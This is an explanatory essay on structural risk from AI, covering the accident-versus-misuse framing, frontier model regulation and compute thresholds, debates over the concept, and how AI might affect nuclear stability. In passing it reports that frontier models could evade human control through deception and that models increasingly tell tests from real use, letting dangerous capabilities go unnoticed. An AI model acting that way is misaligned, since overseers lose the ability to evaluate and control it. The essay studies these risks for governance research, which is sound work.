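# Structural risk from AI and the turn to regulating individual frontier models

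## Accidents, misuse and the early field of AI governance

Structural risk from artificial intelligence (AI) arises when AI changes the incentives and environment in which people, companies and states make decisions, or when existing incentives push them to build or use AI dangerously. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) proposed this perspective in *Thinking About Risks From AI* to complement two more familiar ones, which trace harm to accidents and to misuse. By 2023 the most influential policy proposals dealt with accidents and misuse involving single, highly capable AI models, and the United States and the European Union soon attached legal duties to individual models of that kind.

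Both developments belong to the field of AI governance. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda for the field, distinguished it from AI safety. Safety research deals with the technical questions of how to build AI, while governance research deals with the institutions and contexts in which people build and use it. For example, safety research might look for a way to stop a model from deceiving its users, and governance research might examine who should be liable when it does. The two overlap in practice, since a law requiring safe models depends on methods for making and checking them.

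### Accident risk and misuse risk

Accident risk is the risk of harm from an AI system that behaves in ways its makers or users did not intend. The standard example in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article is a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. The obvious remedy is better engineering, so that people can inspect how a system works and it does not fail badly in conditions its designers did not foresee. The potential harm grows as companies build AI into vehicles and energy systems, where one failure can hurt many people.

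Misuse risk is the risk of harm from people who use AI unethically, most clearly those with malicious intent. One example is the deepfake, a realistic but synthetic photo, video or audio recording. Someone might use one to disrupt politics, say by circulating a speech that a candidate never gave. Ordinary engineering improvements do little to prevent this because the software is already doing what its user wants, so remedies focus on the user instead. By 2019, researchers had begun to discuss reviewing AI papers before publication to keep dangerous methods from people who would misuse them.

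Zwetsloot and Dafoe described this two-way division as "a prevailing approach in the field". They based this on introductory discussions of AI and comments by scholars and journalists, not on a count, and they wanted to change the habit. Later practice partly supports their description. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, still lists malicious use and malfunctions as its first two categories of risk. It adds a third category, systemic risks, for risks from AI's wide adoption, such as effects on labour markets and human autonomy.

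The older categories, accidents and misuse, are appealing because each identifies someone whose behaviour a policy could change, such as a careless engineer or a malicious user. The 2019 objection was that both focus only on the last step before a harm. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* describes structure as a perspective that can also help to explain accidents and misuse, rather than as a third category alongside them.

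### Externalities and collective action problems

Arguments about structural risk rely heavily on the economic idea of a negative externality, a harm that falls on people other than those who cause it. A factory that dumps waste in a river saves money while the towns downstream pay for clean water, and the factory's owners have little reason to stop unless someone makes them. Similarly, a company might release a model that makes fraud cheaper and collect the revenue while the victims bear the loss.

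Dafoe applied the idea to dangers on a much larger scale. His agenda listed four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI:

- totalitarian rule that surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons make very hard to overthrow;
- war between great powers, whether one of them starts it deliberately to forestall a rival or stumbles into it;
- superhuman AI systems whose goals do not fully match human values;
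- a slow erosion of values, as competition forces everyone to give up what they care about in order to keep up.

Dafoe treated all four as negative externalities that were unusually hard to manage, because the harms could be extreme and would spill across borders and generations. No single government would bear all the harm from its own choices. The list also shows how broad the field's concerns were before the turn to frontier models. Only the third item is mainly about how an AI system behaves, and Dafoe thought even that risk was likely to be much greater if laboratories and countries were racing, because safety work plausibly takes time and money.

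Racing is an example of a collective action problem, in which each actor does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. In a hypothetical example, two companies must each decide whether to spend six months testing a new model before release. If both test, each gains 3 units. If both skip the tests, each gains only 1, because accidents damage the whole industry. If only one skips, it captures the market and gains 4, while the other gets 0. Each company therefore gains more by skipping, whether its rival tests (4 instead of 3) or skips (1 instead of 0). As a result, both skip and get 1 each, when both could have had 3.

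Neither company in this example is malicious or has made a technical mistake. Persuading one of them to be more careful would mostly hand the market to the other, but changing the payoffs does help. Suppose a regulator imposes a fine of 2 on any company that skips the tests. Skipping then yields 2 against a rival that tests and −1 against a rival that skips, so testing becomes the better choice in both cases. Somebody must have the authority to levy the fine, however. A government can do it within a country if its regulators are competent, but as Zwetsloot and Dafoe noted, no overarching authority exists between countries.

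### Models, compute and evaluations

"Foundation model" is a basic technical term in the later policy debate. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses it for a model that developers train on broad data and that they or others can adapt to a wide range of tasks. A large language model, the familiar example, first learns to predict the next fragment of text, and people can use the abilities it gains in a chatbot, a translation service or a programming tool. By contrast, the system that suggests the next video on a website performs only that task.

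In the same paper, Anderljung and colleagues define a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples include enabling a non-expert to make a new biological or chemical weapon, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. They used the word "could" because they wanted developers to take precautions before anyone knew whether a given model was dangerous. The harm they had in mind was large-scale physical harm or disruption "resulting from intentional misuse or accident", which builds the two-way division of 2019 into the definition of what to regulate. That definition would not easily cover a model that works as intended and that nobody abuses, but that pushes rival companies or armies into reckless decisions.

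Regulators also need a way to decide which models to examine, and they usually use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A model consists largely of numbers called parameters, which a computer adjusts repeatedly as the model processes its training data. Training compute is commonly measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single calculation on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals and very large values.

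*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the scale of training compute with the Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI. One A100 can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 10,000 such chips about a year, assuming none of them ever slowed down or stopped.

The total number of operations (FLOP) is easy to confuse with the number per second (FLOP/s). US Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), used both. It set an initial reporting threshold for models at more than 10²⁶ operations in total, and a separate one for computing clusters able to perform 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the total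 for models.

A compute threshold is a legal trigger of the first sort. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act uses that phrase to mean large-scale risk from a model's capabilities, which is not what Bengio and colleagues mean by it. Heim and Koessler defend such thresholds as a first filter because more compute has tended to produce more capable models, developers can estimate the figure before training starts, and outsiders such as cloud providers can help verify it. But they call compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk, and they want closer scrutiny to determine which safeguards a model needs.

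That scrutiny includes model evaluation, which means testing a model to find out what it can do and how it tends to behave. Anderljung and colleagues recommend assessing which dangerous capabilities a model has and how reliably it does what its user or developer intends. To test for dangerous capabilities, testers usually define an unwanted behaviour, such as giving usable instructions for a weapon, and then try every means they can think of to draw it out. Attacking a system in this way to find its flaws is called red-teaming. Its weakness is that failing to produce a behaviour does not prove the model is incapable of it. This problem has become worse, because Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed.

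Even better evaluations would not capture the collective action problem described above, because they measure properties of a model and the problem depends on the relation between two companies. *Frontier AI Regulation* makes a similar concession when it says that knowing a model's capabilities is not enough, and that regulation must keep track of how those capabilities interact with "wider systems of institutions and incentives". But this remark comes in a short passage on risk assessment, and the safety standards the paper then proposes mostly concern what a developer should do with its own model.

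### The organisations and the sequence of events

Four research organisations recur in this history. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future, and it closed in April 2024. The Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, began inside that institute in 2018 under Allan Dafoe and became an independent non-profit in 2021. The astronomer Martin Rees, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the philosopher Huw Price set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012. CSER says on its *About us* page that it aims to reduce the risk of human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. The Center for AI Safety describes itself in *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI* as a San Francisco non-profit that conducts safety research, helps build the field and advocates safety standards.

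Zwetsloot and Dafoe published their article on 11 February 2019. In July 2023 Anderljung and colleagues proposed safety standards, registration and reporting requirements, and enforcement for frontier models. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the federal government about their training plans, security and red-teaming results. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). In the same month Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in each, without any sudden takeover.

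### Displacement or division of labour

This sequence raises the questions of whether the turn to frontier models drew attention away from structural risk, and whether research on gradual disempowerment and power concentration has since brought that attention back. Power concentration is the prospect that AI will let a very small group gain control over a state or over humanity's future.

On the displacement reading, the answer to the first question is yes, because frontier regulation drew researchers, funders and legislators towards testing models and away from problems that such tests cannot detect. Kulveit and colleagues offer some support for this. They write that discussion of AI risk has largely centred on deliberate misuse and on abrupt action by misaligned systems, and that these two scenarios motivated most work on existential risk from AI, both technical and in governance. But this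 is a sketch in the introduction to a paper that sets out an alternative, and it covers only work on existential risk, so it offers little evidence about nuclear strategists or economists who study automation.

The rival reading is that frontier regulation was only ever meant to cover part of the problem, with other work covering the rest. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their proposals "should only be one part of a broader policy portfolio". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes a similar position on engineering work. It cites the 2019 article and describes structural risks as harms that nobody intends and that build up slowly enough to leave time for a response. It then sets them aside because a single technical solution is unlikely and because deciding what counts as a solution may require a wider political discussion. That is a reasonable limit for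 engineers to set, but it does not show that anyone else is working on structural risks.

Both readings accept that the 2023 proposals for frontier models left most structural risk to others, but they disagree about what happened to it. The division-of-labour reading holds only if other people were working on structural risk, with their own laws, budgets and research. For the displacement reading to be right, that work must have declined, and whether it did depends on how it is measured. AI governance grew quickly in these years, so work on structural risk could have shrunk as a share of the field while increasing in absolute terms.

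## What structural risk means and how well the concept holds up

Researchers who write about structural risk define the term differently, so whether work on it declined after 2019 depends on which definition is used. Part of the difficulty comes from the original article, which presented structure as a way of looking at any risk but explained it with examples that sound like a new class of risks.

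### The argument of 2019

Zwetsloot and Dafoe reasoned in four steps:

1. People who analyse accidents and misuse tend to look only at the last step in a chain of causes, such as the person who misused a system or the system that failed.
2. The chain is often much longer, which gives policymakers more places to intervene.
3. In many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would leave the level of risk almost the same.
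4. Policy therefore has to change the situation as well, by shifting the behaviour of many agents together.

The argument depends mostly on step 3, because steps 1 and 2 show only that governments have more options than they may realise. If one careful engineer could reliably prevent a disaster at the last moment, a government could train careful engineers and ignore the earlier causes.

The argument relies on social scientists' distinction between agency, meaning what a person or organisation chooses to do, and structure, meaning the circumstances and incentives in which they choose. Analysts of misuse ask what would have happened if a malicious person had had different motives or no access to the technology. Analysts of accidents ask what a more patient, competent or cautious engineer would have done. Both imagine changing a single agent, whereas structural analysts leave the agents roughly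 as competent and well-meaning as they are and imagine changing their circumstances.

The article's historical example is the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn largely defensive decisions, made under great uncertainty, into a general war. The railways worked as designed, and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged that scholars still debate how much the railways mattered, so the example illustrates how a technology that works properly could make war more likely but does not establish that the railways did.

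They also compared risk to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may help more than asking what set off the slide. A made-up example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose 20 skiers cross a slope and each independently has a 10% chance of starting an avalanche. The chance that at least one starts an avalanche is about 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). Training one skier so well that she never starts one lowers this only to 86% (1 − 0.9¹⁹). Halving everyone's chance, say by moving the route to gentler ground, lowers it to 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). An instructor would have to make about ten of the 20 skiers perfectly safe to do as well.

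These figures assume that the skiers are all equally dangerous. If one reckless skier had an 80% chance of starting a slide and the other 19 had a 1% chance each, the overall risk would be 83%, and keeping the reckless skier off the mountain would cut it to 17%. Step 3 is therefore a factual claim, and whether it is true depends on the danger in question. It is most plausible where many actors could each cause the harm, or where a rival would quickly replace anyone who held back. Someone who thinks a handful of developers account for most of the danger from AI could accept the whole argument and still want to regulate those developers first.

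### Effects in both directions

AI can change the structure in which people act, and existing structures can change how people build and use AI.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggested looking for AI's effects on structure by asking, for example, whether a technology makes defensive moves harder to tell from offensive ones, or makes a competition look more like a winner-take-all contest. By 2019, analysts had explored such effects most clearly for nuclear deterrence. Similarly, in computer security, states already have reasons to break into one another's networks before a crisis starts, and those reasons become stronger if AI helps attackers more than defenders. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also discussed possible economic effects, such as AI favouring very large companies, making it cheaper to replace workers with machines, or making personal data more profitable to collect. All of these effects could occur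 without a malfunction or malicious intent.

The main example of structure influencing AI is a crash in early 2018, when a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had deliberately switched the brake off. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

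The Uber case fits step 3 imperfectly, because one manager who insisted on keeping the brake on could have saved this particular life. But step 3 concerns the level of risk across many companies and tests, and the next team under the same pressure might well make the same choice. Zwetsloot and Dafoe accepted that more and better engineers might have helped. They added that making such crashes less likely also meant changing career and market pressures, for example through regulation and liability rules that bind every competitor.

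Countries face similar pressure and have no regulator above them. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, knew that autonomous weapons carried a serious risk of accidents. He said the United States would probably adopt them only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by operating at machine speed.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend shared norms and institutions for problems of this kind, but they acknowledge the obstacles. Governments would have to agree on what the problem is and where to draw the lines, find technical ways to monitor compliance, and be able to punish violators credibly. They cite the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as one precedent. They also wanted historians and social scientists to join the engineers and ethicists in AI policy, because many of them study how outcomes such as war and climate change can come about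 without anyone wanting them.

### Dafoe's extension to existential risk

Dafoe developed the idea in a September 2020 essay, *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact*. He wrote mainly for people concerned with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or some other destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Many of them came to the field through what he called the superintelligence perspective, which centres on an AI agent with abilities far beyond any human's.

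Dafoe also described two other perspectives. In the ecology perspective, there is a large and varied population of AI systems instead of a single agent, and some of these systems are more like services or corporations than agents. In the general-purpose technology perspective, AI is comparable to steam power or electricity, which transformed economies and armies without being intelligent. He used the combustion engine to show why these two perspectives draw attention to structural risk. The engine contributed to urban sprawl, strategic bombing and climate change, but it is hard to name one person who could have prevented them by behaving better.

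Dafoe thought superintelligence could be enough to cause an existential catastrophe, but that AI could also raise the risk of one indirectly, as an existential risk factor. For instance, if social media leaves democracies less able to deliberate, their governments may handle advanced AI badly. Dafoe compared this to cancer, where policies that reduce smoking can do more good than investment in chemotherapy. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) took the same approach, tracing indirect routes to catastrophe from AI systems that already existed or soon would.

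The choice of perspective affects where researchers should work. Dafoe argued that the more someone expects a sudden superintelligence, the more sense it makes to concentrate on the few groups likely to build it and on their safety expertise. He thought someone who expects risk from many directions should draw on a much wider range of social science and policy. He was unsure which view was right and favoured a broad portfolio.

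The essay also extends the problem of racing beyond safety to anything else people value that makes them less competitive, such as privacy or equality. Dafoe called this value erosion. Dafoe's 2022 chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* applies the same reasoning to the long-run future. If nobody governs military and economic competition, whatever competes best may prevail, whether or not it is good for humanity.

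Value erosion requires a trade-off, and competition does not always create one. Car buyers will pay for safety, so manufacturers advertise it and try to outdo each other. The argument applies to safety measures that do not help a company compete, especially those that protect people who are not its customers. The pressure to cut corners is greatest when the contest is close, because a company that is far ahead or far behind gains little by doing so.

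### A perspective or a category

Sam Clarke, a researcher at GovAI, and the policy researcher Jess Whittlestone worked on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* because they had become confused about which risks the concept covered. The Uber crash, for example, looks like an accident but also has structural causes. This overlap is not a problem if structure is a perspective that an analyst can apply to any risk, but then it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk from AI is structural. They suggested asking instead how important structural causes are to a particular risk, or how much changing people's incentives would reduce that risk compared with other measures.

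Other researchers have used the term as a category anyway. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) lists accident, misuse and structural risks among those that organisations must manage. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of the software tools available to AI agents, lists structural risks alongside misuse, misalignment and mistakes.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Dafoe co-wrote with many others, uses the same four headings and warns that they are "not a categorization", because they overlap and leave gaps. Yet it defines structural risks as harms involving several people, organisations or AI systems that would not have been prevented by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. Step 3 of the 2019 argument was a claim about many situations, and this definition uses it to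 decide which harms count as structural. The paper also sets structural risks aside as a group, which treats them as a category despite its warning.

The single-agent test can conflict with the paper's other condition, that a harm must build up slowly enough to leave time for a response. Suppose two countries' autonomous weapons turned a border incident into a war within minutes. Perhaps no single change by either side would have prevented the war, in which case it would pass the test but fail the condition about time.

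Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote of a "structural perspective" throughout their 2019 article, which favours Clarke and Whittlestone's view. Funders and legislators still need a boundary to decide which projects to support and which harms to regulate. One solution is to treat structure as a matter of degree, so that a risk is more structural the more of it remains when the most dangerous single agent behaves well. On the slope with 20 equally dangerous skiers, perfect behaviour by one of them cuts the 88% risk by little more than one percentage point. On the slope with the reckless skier, perfect behaviour by that skier cuts the 83% risk by 66 points.

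### Whether "accident" hides negligence

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) objected to the terms "accident" and "misuse" more strongly than Zwetsloot and Dafoe had. He considers most existential risk ("x-risk") from AI structural, like climate change, and expects companies to deploy AI recklessly unless regulation stops them. In his view, calling the result an accident suggests that nobody could have foreseen it, while calling it misuse suggests that someone set out to destroy the world. He thinks almost nobody wants that, but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of catastrophe for a large personal benefit, so neither term describes them well.

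Rohin Shah, later the lead author on the Google DeepMind paper, replied that the connotations are the opposite for a product on the market. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or company did wrong. Krueger called this a good point but still worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers merely need to be more careful, when developers have incentives to be less careful.

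Published definitions differ on this question. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential agenda for technical research, defines accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour by machine learning systems, which leaves open whether someone was careless. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reserves the word for failures that happen despite developers' good intentions and reasonable safety practices. On that definition, harm caused by a company that skips reasonable precautions is neither an accident nor misuse, so Krueger's gap exists in at least part of the literature.

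Steven Byrnes, another researcher in the discussion, defended the everyday use of "accident" but agreed that the pair of terms leaves something out. He thought neither label fitted a hypothetical war in which the AI systems on both sides do what their generals want and the fighting wipes out humanity.

Krueger's post and a comment on Clarke and Whittlestone's post both point to a finer scale that lawyers use to grade blame. The table applies this scale to invented variants of the Uber case. In all the variants but the last, the engineers switch off the brake, and only their knowledge and aims differ.

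| Legal term | Invented variant |
|---|---|
| Intent | The engineers switch off the brake in order to injure someone. |
| Oblique intent | They do not want to injure anyone, but know that switching it off will. |
| Recklessness | They know that it might injure someone and go ahead. |
| Negligence | They never consider the danger, although they should have. |
| Accident | They leave the brake on, and it fails because of a defect that no reasonable test would have found. |

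Krueger found it hard to believe that the real engineers did not realise they were making the car less safe. If they did realise, the case would be close to recklessness. Clarke largely agreed, and had by then come to doubt that the labels "accident", "misuse" and "structural" were worth using. Harm often comes from a mixture of bad intentions, incompetence and bad incentives, and it is unclear what it would mean to call one of them the main cause.

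The legal scale is better than the older pair for judging one company's conduct, but it does not explain why several competing companies might all behave recklessly at once. To explain that, an analyst has to look at what the companies gain by it. The two kinds of analysis are compatible, since a court can hold a company responsible for a death while a legislature removes the pressure that would lead the next company to take the same risk.

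Shah's worry that calling a risk "structural" excuses people has a longer history in the study of technology. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Dafoe discussed historians and sociologists who reject claims that technology develops by its own logic, partly because such claims deprive citizens of a say. Dafoe answered that technology only creates options, and that military and economic competition forces people to take them. Reformers who ignore this may waste their effort on changes that meet equally strong resistance from the system. That is sensible advice, but it does not show that an executive who claims to have no choice is right. Outsiders need evidence about the particular market to tell a real constraint from an excuse.

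### Whether the concept is too broad

The concept was loosely defined from the start. Dafoe's 2019 slides, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, list eight structural sources of risk, including competitive incentives, high uncertainty and the highly technical nature of AI. The same eight appear earlier in the slides as properties that make AI hard to govern. If everything that makes AI hard to govern is a structural source of risk, the term excludes very little.

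Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, divides the subject into three groups, two of which resemble the two directions in the 2019 article. Antecedent structural causes are circumstances that lead people to build or release AI dangerously, such as a norm of publishing models openly even though others can strip out their safeguards. Antecedent AI system causes start with the technology, as when the algorithms that select social media posts change what voters read and believe.

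Kilian's third group consists of harmful feedback loops, in which each side's response makes the problem worse. In one example, China's policy of merging civilian and military research increases American distrust, and the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips. A black market in chips then grows and China speeds up its own production, which intensifies the race. Kilian traces all three groups to problems of trust, power and incentives, and maps these problems at levels ranging from individuals to the whole world.

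The classification helps analysts look for causes, but it does not separate structural risks from other risks. Kilian lists the use of AI to design a bioweapon under AI system causes, although it is a standard example of misuse. He lists the hurried release of an untested, misaligned model under structural causes, although many people would call the result an accident. He concedes that choosing where to start in a loop is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem" and that most AI risks have structural underpinnings.

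The concept can still be useful, because structural causes matter a great deal in some cases and very little in others. Its breadth does little harm when an analyst names a specific mechanism and a change that would weaken it. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) does this for leaders who ask language models to help with decisions about an uncertain future. Hard problems make leaders want help, but also make it difficult for them to notice when the help is wrong. They come to trust the model too much and check it less. Other organisations copy them, and over time people lose practice in making such judgements themselves.

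Each link in Pilditch's chain suggests a different remedy, such as testing models on this kind of decision, telling users where the models fail, or changing the prompts and measures of success to suit the problem. His argument is theoretical, and he did not measure the loop's strength. When he wrote, there was little evidence that language models were good at such decisions. Better models would weaken that part of the argument, but the loop could continue as long as users cannot tell good advice from bad.

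*GT-HarmBench* (2026) makes the idea more precise in another way, by sorting risks from interactions among AI systems into simple games with two players and two choices each, like the example of the two companies deciding whether to test their models. It then proposes changes to the rules that could improve the joint outcome. The games show which incentive causes the problem, but they leave out most of the history and politics that shape a real conflict.

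Safety engineering can help decide where to act. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) uses its concept of a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm but has not yet done so, and recommends concentrating on the places where a system's structure creates one. The best remedy is to design the system so that the hazard never arises. In the Uber case, one hazard was that a team under pressure could disable an emergency brake. A company could remove that hazard by requiring approval from someone outside the team.

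Structural explanations can also apply inside a single company. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) draws on three earlier technological disasters to argue that AI companies may drift towards failure without negligence or malice, even while they complete every safety test and review. If so, a government that relies on companies' own evaluations may miss the drift. However, the evidence is a historical comparison, and judging how common such drift is would require including companies that tested their products and had no disaster.

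Google DeepMind's paper calls structural risks a much bigger category than the other risk categories and notes that each risk often needs its own approach, frequently with new norms or institutions that an AI developer cannot provide. Governments are better placed to act because they already deal with externalities one at a time, through separate laws on pollution, bank failures and road safety.

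It is easier to describe how AI could create structural risks than to show that it has. *How are AI agents used?* describes the structural risks of AI agents as mostly theoretical and not yet realised. That judgement covers only agents, but AI's structural effects are hard to observe in general, because AI may be absent from the final harm. If AI made a government fear that its nuclear weapons could be destroyed, and the government struck first, the resulting war might involve no AI. To demonstrate such an effect, researchers have to trace it through the details of a particular field.

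## AI and nuclear stability, 2017 to 2020

In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe used nuclear deterrence as an example of structural risk from AI. The concern is that AI could make a country's nuclear weapons easier to find.

### Retaliation and the fear of losing it

A government that could destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack might be tempted to try. It has much less reason to do so if some of those weapons would survive and devastate its own cities. Strategists call an attack on the enemy's nuclear weapons a counterforce strike, and the ability to retaliate after one a second-strike capability. If both sides can retaliate, neither has a strong incentive to strike first, a condition called strategic stability. In *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020) add to this definition that neither side should have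 an incentive to build up its arsenal.

Countries protect their nuclear weapons by putting them in reinforced silos, hiding and moving them, and having many of them. The United States, Russia and China moved some of their missiles to submarines or mobile launchers because accurate warheads had made silos vulnerable. A missile on a truck survives only by staying hidden, because it is easy to destroy once the enemy finds it.

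AI could make missile launchers and submarines harder to hide by searching the images and signals from satellites, drones and underwater sensors, which collect far more than human analysts can examine. A country that relied on those weapons might then fear losing all of them in one attack. In a crisis, its leaders would have reasons to put their forces on higher alert, let field commanders decide when to fire, or even strike first. Their enemy would see some of these preparations and might respond with its own. This could happen even if every AI system worked correctly and neither side used an AI weapon.

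### An example with 20 launchers

To see how good the attacker's search would have to be, suppose a country has 20 mobile launchers and the attacker strikes them all at once. If the attacker has the same probability, *p*, of finding and destroying each launcher, independently of the others, the chance that none survives is *p*²⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher (*p*) | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
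|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | About one in a million |
| 0.9 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

Most of the danger comes from the attacker's final improvements. An attacker who improves from 0.5 to 0.9 still has an 88% chance of facing at least one surviving launcher, but a further improvement to 0.99 cuts that chance to 18%. A country could therefore feel safe for decades and then lose most of its security through a fairly small advance in its enemy's sensors.

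The assumption of independence greatly affects the result. Suppose instead that the attacker relies on a single network of sensors and software that works 95% of the time, finding every launcher when it works and none when it fails. Each launcher still has a 95% chance of being destroyed, but the attacker's chance of destroying all 20 rises from 36% to 95%. The attacker has a 5% chance of destroying none.

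Decoys help the defender. Suppose the country adds 20 decoys that look just like its 20 launchers, and the attacker can target only 30 of the 40 objects, chosen at random. If each targeted launcher has a 99% chance of being destroyed, the chance that none survives drops from 82% without decoys to about 0.02% with them.

Both sides also have to guess *p*. If the defender believes *p* is 0.99 when it is really 0.5, the defender will prepare for an 82% chance of losing everything when the real chance is one in a million. An attacker who believes *p* is 0.99 when it is really 0.9 will expect an 82% chance of success but have only a 12% chance.

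### The case that arsenals are becoming vulnerable

In 2017 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that technology was opening a "new era of counterforce". According to their Belfer Center summary, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance in 2017. They concluded that a plausible strike could eliminate even 200 silos. An attacker firing three of the 2017 warheads at each silo would need 600 warheads and, if failures were independent, would have an 82% chance of destroying all 200.

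Better navigation and missile guidance account for that change. Lieber and Press expected several other technologies, including AI, cyber operations and anti-submarine warfare, to compound it. AI matters more to their argument about hidden weapons. Ludvik (2017) explains in *Article Review 88* that they mapped how much of North Korea's road network modern sensors could watch, and found the country's mobile missiles vulnerable. But they acknowledged in a footnote that this result did not apply directly to countries as large as Russia and China. They had to rely on Cold War evidence for submarines because current capabilities are secret.

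Lieber and Press concluded that further nuclear arms cuts could make a first strike more tempting if sensors and conventional weapons keep improving and countries cut only their nuclear weapons. An attacker would have fewer targets to destroy and better means of destroying them.

*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) looked further ahead and concentrated on AI. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, held three workshops in May and June 2017, each with 15 to 19 participants, on the period up to 2040. The participants, who included nuclear specialists, AI researchers and officials, broadly agreed that advanced AI could seriously weaken strategic stability but disagreed about how.

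One group, mostly nuclear experts, concluded that AI could let a state track its enemy's mobile forces. Another included a specialist in generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network learns to produce fakes that another cannot detect. That group expected states to use similar methods to fool the tracking software. Geist and Lohn noted that such deception could restore the defender's confidence, but could also encourage an attacker who believed it could fool the other side's warning system.

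Geist and Lohn also used a RAND model to show that an attacker who finds a mobile launcher may still miss it, because it can drive away while the missile is in flight. If the missile took ten minutes to arrive, the attacker would need three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton warheads to cover one launcher. One or two accurate cruise missiles fired from nearby would be enough. The attacker would therefore have to move weapons close to its enemy's territory, and its chance to strike would last only minutes. The defender, seeing those weapons arrive, might decide that it had to fire its own missiles or lose them. Geist and Lohn suggested agreements to keep such weapons at a distance, which would reduce the danger without restricting AI.

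### Fear as a cause in its own right

Geist and Lohn argued that a tracking system could be destabilising even if it did not work, as long as the other side believed it did. They thought a system that nearly worked might be more dangerous than one that already did. There was some evidence of such fears in Russia, which was returning to large missiles in silos and developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone called Status-6. Russia would probably have to launch the silo missiles during an attack to avoid losing them. Geist and Lohn linked both decisions to anxiety about whether Russia's existing forces could survive. Russia was also worried about American missile defences and precision weapons, so neither decision shows how much of that anxiety was due to AI.

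The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) studied these reactions in a two-year project with workshops in Europe, Asia and the United States. It published three volumes of regional perspectives before the final report by Boulanin and colleagues. They expected the newest AI to take many years, perhaps decades, to become usable military equipment, but thought that plans for it could cause trouble much sooner. An insecure country might:

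- join a race for military AI and lower its safety standards to keep up;
- expand or modernise its nuclear arsenal;
- abandon a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, such as those of China and India;
- keep more weapons ready for immediate launch;
- automate part of its system for retaliation.

Software makes these reactions more likely because outsiders cannot easily inspect it. A foreign government can count a rival's missiles in satellite photographs, but it cannot see how well the rival's software recognises missiles. Even so, Boulanin and colleagues found it hard to imagine AI alone causing the use of nuclear weapons, and they expected hostile relations and poor communication to matter at least as much. In February 2019, for example, India and Pakistan carried out airstrikes on each other's territory, reportedly without changing the alert status of their nuclear weapons.

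### The case that arsenals remain survivable

Sceptics think these arguments underestimate how hard a disarming strike would be. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argued in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that an attacker's sensors would have to detect a submarine, identify it correctly and follow it until a weapon came within range. The attacker would have to do this for every enemy submarine at nearly the same time, because an attack on one would alert the rest.

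Cheap underwater drones would struggle with several of these steps. Small vehicles carry short-range sensors and soon run out of power. They can send little data through water, so they would need relays on the surface or in the air, which an enemy could jam. AI could help process the data, but it would not remove these physical limits. Boulanin and colleagues likewise cite naval experts who regarded the idea of an ocean full of submarine-hunting drones with "extreme scepticism".

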